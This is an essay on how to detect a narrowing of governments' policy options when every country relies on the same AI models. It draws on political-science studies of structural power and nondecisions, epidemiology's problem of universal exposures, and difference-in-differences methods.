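# Detecting narrower policy choice when every country relies on the same AI systems

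## What policy space is and how comparison measures it

Policy space is the set of policies that a government could adopt and sustain without consequences it considers unacceptable. Every government's policy space is limited. A heavily indebted state may be unable to raise spending without alarming its lenders, and a member of a customs union cannot set its own tariffs without leaving the union. Political scientists have mostly judged how much a limit constrains policy by looking for countries, regions or periods in which the limit is weaker and checking whether policy there is different. Reliance on a handful of AI systems may be a new limit, and if it affects all governments at about the same time, researchers may have no less constrained government to compare them with.

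The width of a policy space is how large and varied it is. Policies can't be counted in the abstract, since a single tax can be set at any number of rates, but a rough measure of width is the number of distinct options that a ministry takes as far as costing, the stage at which officials estimate what a proposal would cost. Suppose a housing ministry that wants lower rents takes eight options to costing one year, including a rent cap, a public building program, a tax on empty homes and a cash allowance for tenants. Ten years later it takes only three. The government adopts the cash allowance in both years, so the law doesn't show that width has fallen from eight to three.

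Narrowing, or a loss of width, is different from governments becoming more alike. Two countries can each lose five of eight housing policy options and still have different policies, because each kept the one it already had. Governments with many options can also choose the same policy because it works.

### Options that nobody proposes

Historians can find a bill, a vote or a veto when a proposed policy loses, but there is no such record when nobody proposes it. Often nobody does because of what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions: an actor expects a response and adjusts to it in advance, so the response never occurs. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, give the example of a president who sends Congress only those bills that most lawmakers will probably accept. Because every bill passes, an observer who counted victories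 would conclude that the president dominates Congress, when Congress may have shaped the whole program without rejecting anything. The bills that the president never sent are non-events, things that would have happened under other conditions but did not.

Bachrach and Baratz wanted political scientists to study "nondecision-making" as well as decisions. By this they meant keeping public decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. Debnam (1975) objected in *Nondecisions and Power* that the idea had never become a useful analytic tool, and that it confused covert control by somebody with a general tilt in a community's institutions that favors some issues over others. That objection has force when assigning blame, but it matters less when measuring how wide policy space is, because an option is missing whichever of the two removed it.

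*Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) uses a simple diagram to show how much votes can mislead about influence. Six policies are arranged from left to right. One actor prefers the leftmost and the other prefers the rightmost. Congress considers only two policies, both toward the right, and picks the one further left. The left-hand actor has won the vote, but it would be a mistake to infer that this actor has more influence, because the decisive event came earlier, when the other four policies dropped out of consideration.

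Saying that something removed those four policies implies a counterfactual, which is what the same government, city or person would have done without the constraint. Lukes (2021) argues in *Power* that every attribution of power implies a counterfactual. When two sides openly want different things and one prevails, we know from the loser's demands what the loser would have done. Where there is no conflict, the researcher has to find indirect grounds for the counterfactual and identify how the constraint worked. Lukes thinks both are possible, though he concedes that the evidence will never be conclusive.

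### Structural power

The anticipated reaction is sometimes unplanned. In a market economy, private firms decide where and how much to invest based on the profit they expect. Hacker and Pierson summarize the political scientist Charles Lindblom's argument that if a law makes profits look doubtful, thousands of firms separately invest a little less, jobs disappear, and voters punish the government. Politicians know this and avoid such laws. Political scientists call this structural power, to distinguish it from the instrumental power that businesses exercise through lobbying, campaign money and friends in office.

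Block (1987), in *Revising state theory*, explains why officials of any ideology should care about investment. Tax revenue, the ability to borrow and public support all depend on the level of economic activity. Investors therefore hold a kind of veto, even though most are thinking only about their own returns. Block treats lobbying as secondary, "icing on the cake", because officials would face nearly the same pressure without it.

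He also uses several twentieth-century cases, including Chile under Salvador Allende, to describe what tends to happen when a left-of-center government wins an election and attempts large reforms. Speculators sell the currency because they expect inflation. The government can then reassure business and give up its program. If it continues instead, prices rise, capital leaves and a currency crisis follows. If it then imposes controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange, domestic firms lose confidence too, investment and employment fall, and the government loses its popular support. No step requires capitalists to meet or agree on anything. A government that knows this sequence has good reason not to attempt the reforms, in which case the sequence never occurs and cannot be observed.

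Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, built a model to test the claim that under capitalism every government must protect the essential claims of those who own productive wealth. The supposed limits are structural because they belong to the system and hold whoever wins the election. In the static case, where a policy is already in force, they found the claim false. With suitable taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners of capital is compatible with continued private investment. They found that the claim does hold in a dynamic version, because a policy that would not harm investment once in force still reduces it while owners expect the policy and the government has not yet enacted it. For example, a tax on money that owners take out of their firms need not make investment less attractive than spending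 if it applies equally every year. But if owners expect the tax to start next year, they have a reason to take the money out now. So a government might be able to sustain a policy and still be unable to introduce it, because investment would fall before the policy took effect.

Lindblom called the market a prison for policymakers. His critics replied that policy differs so much between capitalist countries that governments must still have a lot of room to choose. Hacker and Pierson accept that policy differs this much, but conclude that the structural power of business varies. It depends on how credible the threat of lost investment is, and above all on how easily firms can move. It applies only to policies that firms expect to hurt profits, and it can rule out some options without determining which of the others a government picks. This makes the theory testable, because policy should vary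 with the strength of the constraint.

### American social policy before and after 1935

Hacker and Pierson study the late arrival of the American welfare state. In 1929 the United States was the world's leading economic power, but it had almost none of the social insurance that many less industrialized European countries had already adopted. States and localities were responsible for social policy, and Hacker and Pierson argue that the main obstacle was their fear of driving business away. Because a firm could move to a neighboring state far more easily than to another country, the threat of lost investment weighed more heavily on state governments than it would have on the federal government. Earlier scholars had blamed the courts, patronage politics or weak administration.

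Such fear is hard to document directly, although state commissions often cited competition from other states as a reason for delay. One test is whether the laws that passed were cheap for employers or welcome to them, as they should have been if the explanation is right, and they were. Workmen's compensation, which pays injured employees without a lawsuit, spread quickly after 1910, and 95 percent of the 25,000 employers surveyed that year by the National Association of Manufacturers favored it. No state passed old-age, health or unemployment insurance before 1929. Six states had old-age pension laws by then, but each left the decision to its counties, and only about 1,000 people in the whole country received pensions.

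State budgets count against the idea that the states simply disliked spending money. Between 1902 and 1927, education and highways, which helped business, grew from 41.5 to 52.1 percent of state and local spending, while public welfare shrank from 3.3 to 1.9 percent. State governments also put a good deal of effort into model statutes and interstate compacts that would have bound several states to the same social regulation. Nearly all of these efforts failed, but the states would have had little reason to try unless each feared being undercut by the others.

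The most direct evidence is geographical. Some reforms that provoked fierce opposition in the industrial Midwest and Northeast drew little complaint in the Pacific coast states, whose economy was then fairly remote from the national market. Montana, with hardly any industry, was the only state in which a majority of counties approved the optional pensions. Fifteen states, most without much industry, passed minimum wage laws for women. Massachusetts was the only one in the industrial heartland, and its law relied on publicity to enforce the wage. The less industrial states serve as a comparison group because they were under less of the constraint, so their outcomes stand in for what the industrial states would have done without it. The comparison is imperfect because a farming state differs from a manufacturing state in its voters, unions and needs as well as in its fear of losing factories.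 But some of those differences, such as stronger unions, should have favored reform in the industrial states, which makes the pattern harder to explain without the constraint.

The Depression then weakened the constraint. By 1933 a third of American workers had no job. Investment had already collapsed, so politicians feared losing it less. Policymaking also moved to Washington, where competition between the states no longer determined which policies were feasible. In 1935 Congress passed the Social Security Act, which created national old-age insurance, made state unemployment insurance practically compulsory, and funded aid for the elderly poor and for dependent children.

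Employers still did not support the idea. Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, one of the few who worked with the administration, estimated that about 5 percent of employers favored anything of the kind. Groups of employers made three visible but unsuccessful attempts to change the bill, including one to exempt firms that already had pension plans. Some businessmen publicly endorsed the legislation, but Hacker and Pierson read much of this as another anticipated reaction, this time by the weaker side. In 1934 the chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers privately described fellow employers as ready to "support something which they themselves don't believe in" because they expected a law in any case. Public statements are therefore no more reliable than votes as evidence of preferences.

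Hacker and Pierson infer employers' influence from variation in policy outcomes. Most employers opposed social insurance both before 1929 and in 1935, but it failed in the first period and passed in the second, after they had lost power to stop it. Much else had changed too. The 1932 election gave the Democrats majorities of 311 to 116 in the House and 60 to 35 in the Senate, unions were growing, and a mass movement was demanding pensions for the old. A before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of policymaking moving to Washington, and Hacker and Pierson treat the loss of structural power as one cause among several.

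One detail in their account helps separate these explanations. Public pressure for unemployment insurance grew sharply in the early 1930s, while the decision still lay with the states, but only Wisconsin enacted a program before federal action was imminent. Its law was mild enough that employers there soon liked it. Greater demand was evidently not enough while states still had to compete for firms. But state finances had collapsed by then, so lack of money may explain part of the inaction.

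Peter Swenson, a political scientist, reads the same history differently. He argues that the reformers designed the act to suit what important employers would later support, so the eventual peace between business and Social Security is evidence of business influence from the start. Hacker and Pierson reply that he has little direct evidence of such planning, and that employers adapted to a law they could not repeal. By 1939 only 17.3 percent of executives in a *Fortune* survey wanted to abolish Social Security, though most wanted to change it. The dispute matters for any study of constraint because people's satisfaction with a policy they have lived with for some years may be a product of the policy. Agreement between what they want and what they have therefore does not show that they chose freely.

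### Air pollution in Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes describes at length, is a study of non-events. Crenson wanted to know why many American cities with dirty air never made a political issue of it. He first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social makeup of the population fully explained the differences between cities. He then compared two neighboring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to control its air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

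US Steel had built Gary, and the town owed its prosperity to the firm, while East Chicago had several steel companies. According to Crenson, US Steel kept air pollution off Gary's agenda for years and later influenced the content of the ordinance, all almost without acting. Its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. One frustrated campaigner recalled that something might have come of it "if only there had been a fight". The firm's reputation was enough to discourage people from raising the matter.

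Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what Gary would have done between 1949 and 1962 without US Steel, so East Chicago serves as a stand-in. East Chicago's date of 1949 is the baseline, meaning the value that a quantity had, or would have had, without the constraint. Gary's delay against that baseline was thirteen years. A baseline can also come from a later period, as it partly does for the American states of the 1920s, where some of it comes from the 1930s, when the constraint had weakened.

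A comparison with only one other city is weak evidence. Gary also had a strong party organization in 1949 and East Chicago did not, and either difference could account for the delay. Crenson therefore turned to interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. The pollution issue tended not to flourish where industry had a reputation for power, and it did worse where industry stayed silent about dirty air. Strong parties usually held the issue back too, since clean air provides few of the specific favors that party machines trade in. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, an interaction that a comparison of two cities could not have revealed. The larger comparison relies on leaders' opinions of who was powerful, however, and leaders in a city where an issue had died may have credited industry with more power for that reason.

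Lukes considers Gary an unusually easy case. Hardly anyone disputes that people have an interest in not being poisoned, and it is more than plausible that Gary's citizens would have chosen cleaner air if they could have kept their jobs. It is seldom so obvious which policy a government would prefer. A study of policy options therefore has to rely more on the kind of evidence that Lukes lists as the third advantage, Crenson's data on similar people who lived under less of the constraint.

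Even good comparative data can miss a constraint when a second constraint would produce the same result. Lukes distinguishes cases in which one actor's power changes the result from cases in which two causes are each sufficient to produce it, so that neither makes a difference by itself. For example, American courts struck down a number of social laws before the Depression. If a court would have voided a law anyway, a state with no fear of losing factories would still have ended up without it, and comparing that state with its industrial neighbors would have wrongly suggested that the fear did not matter.

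Both studies depended on places or periods in which the constraint was weaker. Hacker and Pierson used Montana, the Pacific coast and the federal government after 1932. Crenson used East Chicago and those of his 51 cities where industry had less of a reputation for power. If a single firm had always dominated every American city as US Steel dominated Gary, Crenson would have found no city that acted in 1949 and would have had no grounds for saying that Gary acted late.

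## How shared reliance on AI could narrow policy choice

US Steel could keep clean air off Gary's agenda because the city depended on the company. Many governments are starting to depend on AI, mostly language models, which are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents. A few providers serve a large part of the world. A provider is a company or other body that supplies a model or the service through which people use it. Reliance is the degree to which a government or its economy needs AI systems to function as it now does. It could remove policy options because officials everywhere get similar advice, because a government fears losing access to a provider, or because giving up AI would put any country at a disadvantage to rivals that keep it.

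### Similar advice

Suppose housing ministries in thirty countries each ask a language model how to lower rents. The models were trained in similar ways on much of the same text, so they return similar lists of options. Officials estimate the cost of the listed options because a paragraph on each is already in front of them. If none of the lists includes a tax on empty homes, officials have to think of it themselves, so it can drop out of consideration in all thirty countries even though nobody opposed it.

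Some evidence suggests that models return short and similar lists of policy options. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared eight families of openly available models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They asked each model 64 versions of a question about solving the climate crisis, 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher in large post-trained models than in smaller raw ones. Social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became rarer. On poverty and homelessness, the odds of a mention rose about 27-fold for a universal basic income and fell about 22-fold for reforms aimed at landlords.

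The models had to answer in a single sentence, however, which favors the most familiar answer, and a ministry that requested twenty options would get a longer list. When Peter and colleagues told newer commercial models to brainstorm before answering, some neglected topics reappeared, but alternative economic systems remained almost absent. Their baseline was also the raw model, and nobody knows whether the lists officials wrote before AI were any more varied.

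Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide a social budget among twelve areas, six times each for Spain and for Germany. On average, the models gave pensions about 15 percent, compared with 40 to 45 percent of actual European social spending, and gave housing about four times its actual share. Part of the pension gap probably comes from the categories, since the models' budgets also covered education and justice, which the reference figures do not list. The American model GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek each proposed almost the same budget for both countries, although the instructions described different problems in each. But proposals for the same country differed between models. For Spain, Claude, another American model, put 25.6 percent into pensions and GPT-4o put in 7.9 percent, so two ministries using different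 models could have received very different proposals.

Similar advice can narrow policy choice only if people follow it. In an experiment by Fisher and colleagues (2024), which Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe, participants divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a model. Some of the models had a political lean, and participants who talked to those moved their allocations toward that lean even when they had started with different preferences. Officials may be harder to sway because they consult colleagues and answer to a minister.

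The risk also depends on what people ask AI to do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examines programmers in online contests for monoculture, meaning more agreement between AI systems or their users than independent systems would show. AI assistants seem to have made the programmers' code more uniform in style, but their overall approaches stayed diverse. The study suggests that approaches are more likely to become alike when people leave the strategy to the model as well as the details. Policy choice may therefore narrow more when officials ask AI what to do about rents than when they ask it to draft an empty-homes tax they have already chosen.

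### What officials use AI for

Most documented uses come after that choice. Britain's Cabinet Office (2026) told Parliament in May that officials who draft legislation most commonly use AI to check and critique drafts, and that a lead human drafter remains responsible. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, and the office that drafts New Zealand's laws has tested it on explanatory notes (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

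Governments hold consultations earlier, while options are still open. British officials reviewing the water industry in 2025 had more than 50,000 responses to read. The government says a tool called Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. Sorting like this could easily lose a proposal that only three people made, and there is no neutral way to avoid that. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle ran 63 United Nations texts through four methods of analysis and found no technical criterion for choosing between them. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* notes that the British government built Consult itself but runs it on GPT-4o. Tools that other governments build themselves could therefore lose the same proposals if they run on the same model.

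OECD's *AI in Government* describes Parlex, another British tool, which predicts how Parliament will react to a proposal. A team that sees a predicted revolt may drop a clause that a minister would once have tried to pass. If the predicted opposition is smaller than the team feared, it may instead restore an option it had ruled out.

Coburn (2026) reported in *Government by AI?* that the US Transportation Department intends to go further and draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. Officials there think AI could do "80% to 90%" of the work, according to Ascher (2026) in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. An agency that worked this way would leave many small choices about exemptions and deadlines to a model unless its staff reconsidered them.

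The most detailed record comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of 20,000 people. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), a reporter sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions in which officials had worked on laws. Some refused, a handful sent screenshots, and Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, handed over all 1,974 of his ChatGPT sessions. In December 2025, Spell had given ChatGPT data center regulations proposed in another county and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. The city council passed the result less than three months later. The transcripts show where the text came from, but not which other rules Spell would have considered without ChatGPT.

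Published documents give a broader but less detailed view. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese official sources through a detector of AI-written text. The detector flagged almost nothing from 2021, but by early 2026 it flagged an average of 7 percent of the text in the Chinese documents and 5 percent in the American ones. The two American sources closest to AI policymaking showed no sign of AI writing, while two of the strongest Chinese signals came from a regulator and a ministry that make technology policy. Detectors make mistakes and cannot yet reliably distinguish text drafted by AI from text edited by it.

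Practice also varies between countries. About 88 percent of parliaments say they use AI, according to preliminary figures in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments*. But Hosford (2026) reports in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that Irish departments forbid civil servants to use AI to generate answers to parliamentary questions.

This evidence shows that governments rely on AI to some extent, but it is very thin evidence that their policy choices have narrowed. None of it includes a count of the options that a ministry costed before and after its officials began using AI.

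### Fear of losing access

A finance minister might consider a levy on AI companies' revenue after the government has built one provider's model into its tax office and hospitals. Advisers point out that the provider could delay its next model, raise prices or leave the country, and that replacing the current model would take a year. The minister drops the levy before anyone estimates its financial effects, though the provider may never have made a threat or even heard of the idea.

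This resembles the veto that Block attributes to investors, except that investors harm a government through thousands of separate decisions, whereas a single company could decide to withdraw a model. A dominant provider is therefore more like US Steel in Gary. But a provider that withdraws loses a customer, and a government has less reason to fear a withdrawal if it can switch to a competitor or run a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

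Some of the conditions for this kind of pressure exist. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) warns that policymakers may come to rely, sometimes unknowingly, on systems they do not control and whose terms can change without notice. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson told Stokel-Walker that vendor leverage, outages and sudden model changes could all alter decisions. The pressure could also come from a provider's home government. Atkinson and O'Bryan note that export controls increasingly limit who may use the most advanced models.

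Evidence that governments have yielded to AI providers is harder to find. Privacy International says pressure from the AI race is moving the European Union toward deregulation and led Britain to sign agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU and Britain have also said they want investment and growth, which would explain the same behavior without fear of losing access. There appears to be no documented case of a government abandoning a measure to keep access to AI. Such cases would be rare if governments avoided proposing measures they expected providers to oppose, but they would also be rare if providers had no influence.

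### Competition between states

A government can also lose options because of competition from other countries. Suppose it wants human officials to decide every building permit and benefit claim without AI. It expects the delays to cost 1 percent of national income if other countries adopt the same rule, and 6 percent if they do not, because investment would move to places with faster permits. If the government considers any loss above 3 percent prohibitive, the rule is within its policy space only if other countries adopt it too. The American states that tried to agree on common labor laws before 1935 were in a similar position.

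Countries with their own AI companies would face this pressure too, because it comes from rivals' use of AI, not from dependence on a foreign supplier. The pressure would mainly rule out policies that reduce or slow the use of AI, so all eight of the housing ministry's options for lowering rents might remain available.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect states that rely on humans for defense, economic development or regulation to fall behind states that hand more of this work to AI. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. Limits on AI would therefore need international coordination to work.

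They argue more broadly that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run. People influence a state openly by voting, but also because it needs them as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, some of whom may refuse an order. If AI did the work and taxes on its profits funded the state, the government would have less reason to care what citizens want. States that live on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Remedies can create a similar problem elsewhere. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income to make up for lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power, because firms and governments would only be following their ordinary incentives.

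This argument is about people's influence over the state, which is different from the width of its policy choice. A government that no longer needed its citizens might have more policies open to it, including some very cruel ones. The two ideas overlap where politicians turn to AI for advice on what to legislate, and where competition prevents a state from reversing course.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several political indicators, including the complexity of legislation (a rough guide to whether people can still understand it), the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. But laws were growing more complex long before language models, and the role of AI measures exposure to it, not its effect. The influence of democratic mechanisms is closest to what matters, but to say that AI has reduced it, a researcher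 needs to know what it would have been without AI. East Chicago provided that kind of comparison for Gary, but Kulveit and colleagues concede that for many of the systems they discuss "we lack external reference points".

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, and that the society they describe slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. People who see what is happening may organize against it, and political systems may adopt AI at different speeds. If Jedlička is right, some countries will remain less exposed, which would help researchers as well as citizens.

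### Narrowing and convergence

Policy choice can narrow with or without convergence. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) defines convergence as the tendency of policies in different jurisdictions to be or become more alike. For example, the housing ministries of two countries might each estimate the cost of eight options. Country A has a rent cap and country B has a public building program.

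| Case | Options each ministry costs later | Policies later | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing and convergence | Three | Both have a cash allowance | Both ministries ask similar models, and the allowance heads every list |
| Neither | Eight | A has the cap, B has the building program | Officials use models only to check drafts |
| Convergence through learning | Eight | Both have the cap | B studies A's results and prefers them |
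| Narrowing without convergence | Three | A has the cap, B has the building program | Models fit each short list to what the country already does |

The countries' laws look the same in the second and fourth cases. The fourth is quite possible. In the budget experiment, Claude put pensions first for Spain and health first for Germany, so a model can give each country different advice. This result doesn't show whether the advice leaves out more than officials would have.

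Governments have long learned from one another's AI policies. Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national AI strategies and found that 71 supported AI research and 68 supported the ethical use of AI, though the strategies differed on human rights goals and public participation. They conclude that governments have a shrinking opportunity to solve problems independently. But similar strategies do not show that governments had fewer alternatives. Canada published the first national strategy in 2017 and 68 countries had one by the end of 2022, so later governments had many examples to study. Most of them wrote their first strategy before ChatGPT was released.

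### The case that AI widens choice

Kingsland's ordinance could also be an example of learning, since its text came from another county. Using ChatGPT may even have widened the city's choices. Kingsland had no building standards for data centers, and Spell often does work that would otherwise fall to an in-house lawyer or grant writer. Without ChatGPT, the city might have passed an ordinance much later or not at all.

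A policy option gets costed only if someone has the time and knowledge to develop it that far. A large finance ministry has specialists for this, while a small island state may have two overworked economists. If a model can explain how a land tax works and draft the law, the small state gains an option it previously lacked the staff to develop. The tools can also be cheap. The European Parliament's first generative AI project had one staff member and a four-digit budget, according to the IPU, and parliaments can share tools for common tasks such as translation and summarizing. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that the Vermont legislator Monique Priestley developed a bill on state information practices with research support from language models.

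An experiment with public-sector workers gives this view some support. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), people who used AI for a document task produced work of 17 percent higher quality and finished 34 percent faster than a control group, and the weaker performers gained most. On a data task, AI lowered quality by 12 percent and did not make people significantly faster. Costing a policy involves both kinds of work. The models of that time might have helped a small ministry describe more options without helping it estimate their cost. Newer models may well do better.

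The gain could also fade. Computer Weekly points out that officials have traditionally built their expertise by gathering and summarizing evidence, work that models now do efficiently. A ministry that stopped training people this way would have fewer staff able to notice what a model had left out. Training Journal's *Generative AI rollout in government* recommends that officials work on a problem themselves before asking AI for alternatives, which would keep their own ideas among the options.

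These views imply different changes in the width of policy choice. If AI mainly supplies missing expertise, ministries would work out the costs of more options after adopting it, with the largest increase where staff were scarcest. If the main effect is similar advice, width would fall most where officials consult models before forming their own ideas, and the same options would disappear in many countries. If governments fear losing access to AI, they would drop only the measures that providers dislike, and those measures would return once a government could easily switch providers. If competition between states removes options, they would return only when rivals agree to act together.

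Several of these effects could occur at once and partly cancel out. Suppose a large ministry estimates the cost of eight policy options and a small ministry does so for two of those eight. After both adopt AI, each costs the same five options. The average width is still five, because the small ministry has gained three options and the large one has lost three. But the number of options that at least one ministry costs has fallen from eight to five.

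## Why comparison fails when everyone is exposed

If some governments used AI and others did not, researchers could look for these changes by counting the options that ministries cost in each group. In such a study AI reliance is the exposure, meaning the thing whose effect the researchers want to measure, and a government can have any amount of it from none to full. When every government is fully exposed, there is no second group to count. The argument that narrowing would then go undetected has three premises:

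1. Researchers can judge how wide a government's policy space is, compared with what it would have been, only from differences between cases.
2. If all governments rely on AI to the same degree, those differences disappear.
3. Nothing else can supply a baseline.

The argument assumes that detecting AI's effect requires a case not exposed to it, and that no such case exists once every country relies on the same systems. If only countries count as cases, the first assumption is false, since Hacker and Pierson learned a good deal by comparing the United States before and after 1935. If earlier periods also count, the first assumption is more plausible but the second is false, because relying on AI in 2035 cannot change what ministries did in 2015. The argument then depends on the claim that a government's own past is a poor guide to what it would be doing now without AI.

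Even when every country relies on the same AI systems, a government can often detect a loss of policy options by comparing its current options with its earlier ones. A ministry that costed twelve options in 2020 and eight in 2035 knows that it has lost four. But without an unexposed country for comparison, it does not know how many it would have lost anyway because of higher debt or a new trade treaty. Universal exposure therefore mainly prevents researchers from explaining the loss. The loss itself would go unnoticed only if nobody had kept the earlier count.

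Kulveit and colleagues' worry about missing reference points is serious but not conclusive, because its premises can be challenged in other ways. If an official writes in an email that they dropped a levy for fear of offending a provider, that is evidence of a constraint even without a second country for comparison. Reliance may also never become uniform, in which case researchers can compare heavy users with light ones. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026) show in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* that a forecast from each unit's own history can sometimes serve as the baseline in place of a comparison group, at least in the short term.

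### Causes that everybody shares

Epidemiologists have long known a version of this problem. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), Geoffrey Rose imagined a population in which everyone smokes twenty cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people would find no difference in smoking. They would find that the patients were more susceptible and conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Susceptibility would explain which smokers got sick, but the researchers would miss that smoking caused most of the cases.

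His real example was drinking water. Towns in the United Kingdom with softer water tended to have more deaths from heart and circulatory disease. The pattern vanished within Scotland, because all the water there is soft. Soft water may or may not be harmful, but a study comparing Scottish patients with healthy Scots could not have shown which.

Rose also compared the blood pressure of Kenyan nomads with that of London civil servants. It varied about as much in one group as in the other, probably for similar reasons, but the whole London distribution was higher. A doctor who knew only London would have taken its average as normal, since laboratories base their normal ranges on the local population. Similarly, if every housing ministry costed three options, three would look normal, and a ministry that costed four would seem adventurous.

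Pearce (2010), in *Epidemiology in a Changing World*, applies Rose's point to causes that become universal over time, as reliance on AI might. He imagines a population of 10,000 in which half the people smoke, and a later population of the same size in which 90 percent smoke. In both periods, 20 percent of smokers and 2 percent of non-smokers get lung cancer. The last row of this table extends his example to a population in which everyone smokes.

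| Share who smoke | Lung cancer cases | Share of cases caused by smoking | Share of the variation between people that smoking explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,100 | 82% | 8.4% |
| 90% | 1,820 | 89% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 2,000 | 90% | 0% |

As smoking spreads, it causes more of the disease but explains less of the variation in who gets it. A researcher who ranked causes by how much variation they explain would therefore rank smoking lower as it did more harm.

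The table also shows how useful even a small unexposed group can be. When 90 percent of people smoke, there are still 1,000 non-smokers, and smokers have ten times their risk, so a study could find the effect, although it would rest on only 20 cancers among the non-smokers. There are far fewer countries than people to compare. If 95 percent of about 190 countries relied fully on AI, only nine or ten would remain, and they might well be poor, at war or under sanctions, and so a bad guide to what the others would have done without AI.

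Pearce thinks the greater danger is that researchers never suspect a cause that is everywhere. He says lack of exercise has become so ordinary that people need to look at history to notice how much daily life has changed. A generation of officials who had always started from an AI model's list of policy options might find it just as hard to see that the list limits their choices.

A cause that everyone shares can also make other causes look more important than they are. Phenylketonuria is a disease that children develop if they have a particular gene and eat a diet high in phenylalanine, a component of protein. Almost everyone eats such a diet, so the gene explains nearly all the variation and the disease appears purely genetic. Doctors nevertheless prevent it by changing the diet. Similarly, AI advice might remove options only in ministries with too few staff to check it. Once all ministries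 used AI, staff size would explain which ones had lost options. Researchers might recommend hiring more people, which would help, without learning that the small ministries had costed more options before they adopted AI.

### A model with two countries

Economists often analyze this kind of data with a simple equation. Written for policy space, it is:

W(i,t) = a(i) + L(t) + b·D(i,t) + error

W(i,t) is the number of options that country i's ministry estimates the cost of in year t. The term a(i) covers the country's lasting differences from others, such as its constitution. L(t) covers anything that changes width by the same amount everywhere in year t, such as a world recession. D(i,t) is the country's exposure to AI, from 0 for none to 1 for full reliance, and b is the number of options that full reliance adds or removes. The error covers anything else that happens in one country in one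 year. In *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021) start from the same equation, which they describe as a common way to study policies that reach different places at different times.

The usual way to estimate b is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in an exposed group. Taking each group's change over time removes a(i), since a country's lasting features are the same before and after. Subtracting one change from the other removes L(t), since it is the same in both groups.

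Suppose country A starts with 12 options and country B with 10. Over the next decade, causes unrelated to AI remove one option from each, and full reliance removes three.

| What happens | A ends with | B ends with | Change in A minus change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A relies on AI | 8 | 9 | −4 − (−1) = −3 |
| Both rely on AI | 8 | 6 | −4 − (−4) = 0 |
| Only A relies on AI, but competition costs B two options | 8 | 7 | −4 − (−3) = −1 |

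The method correctly returns −3 when only A relies on AI, but it returns 0 when both countries do, even though each has lost three options to AI. This happens because, when D is the same in every country, b·D changes only from year to year, as L(t) does, so the two merge into a single number for each year. That number fell by 4, which fits equally well if AI removed three options and other causes removed one, if AI removed none and other causes removed four, or if AI removed six and other causes added two. A third country would not help, because it would have its own a(i) and the same merged number.

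In the second row, b cannot be estimated, and statistical software would normally drop the AI variable or give an error. But someone who subtracted the two changes would get zero and could easily report that AI had no effect. The zero measures only the relative effect, which is the difference in effect between more and less exposed countries. The common effect, which falls on all countries alike, is −3, and L(t) absorbs it.

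### Countries that adopt at different times

Governments won't all adopt AI on the same day, so researchers can compare early adopters with later ones for a while. If A came to rely on AI in 2025 and B in 2030, B could serve as the comparison group for five years. According to *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025), the standard practice when every unit ends up exposed is to discard all data from the moment the last group starts. In this example, the comparison would end in 2030, when both governments rely on AI.

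This matters most for effects that build up slowly. Suppose relying on AI removes one policy option a year for the first three years, and nothing else changes. Country A starts using AI in year 1 and country B in year 3. By the end of year 2, A has fallen from 12 options to 10 and B still has 10, so comparing their changes correctly shows a loss of two. In year 3, both countries lose one option. A researcher who used A as the comparison for B would conclude that B's first year of AI had no effect. A has now lost three options in total, but no unexposed country remains to measure that loss against.

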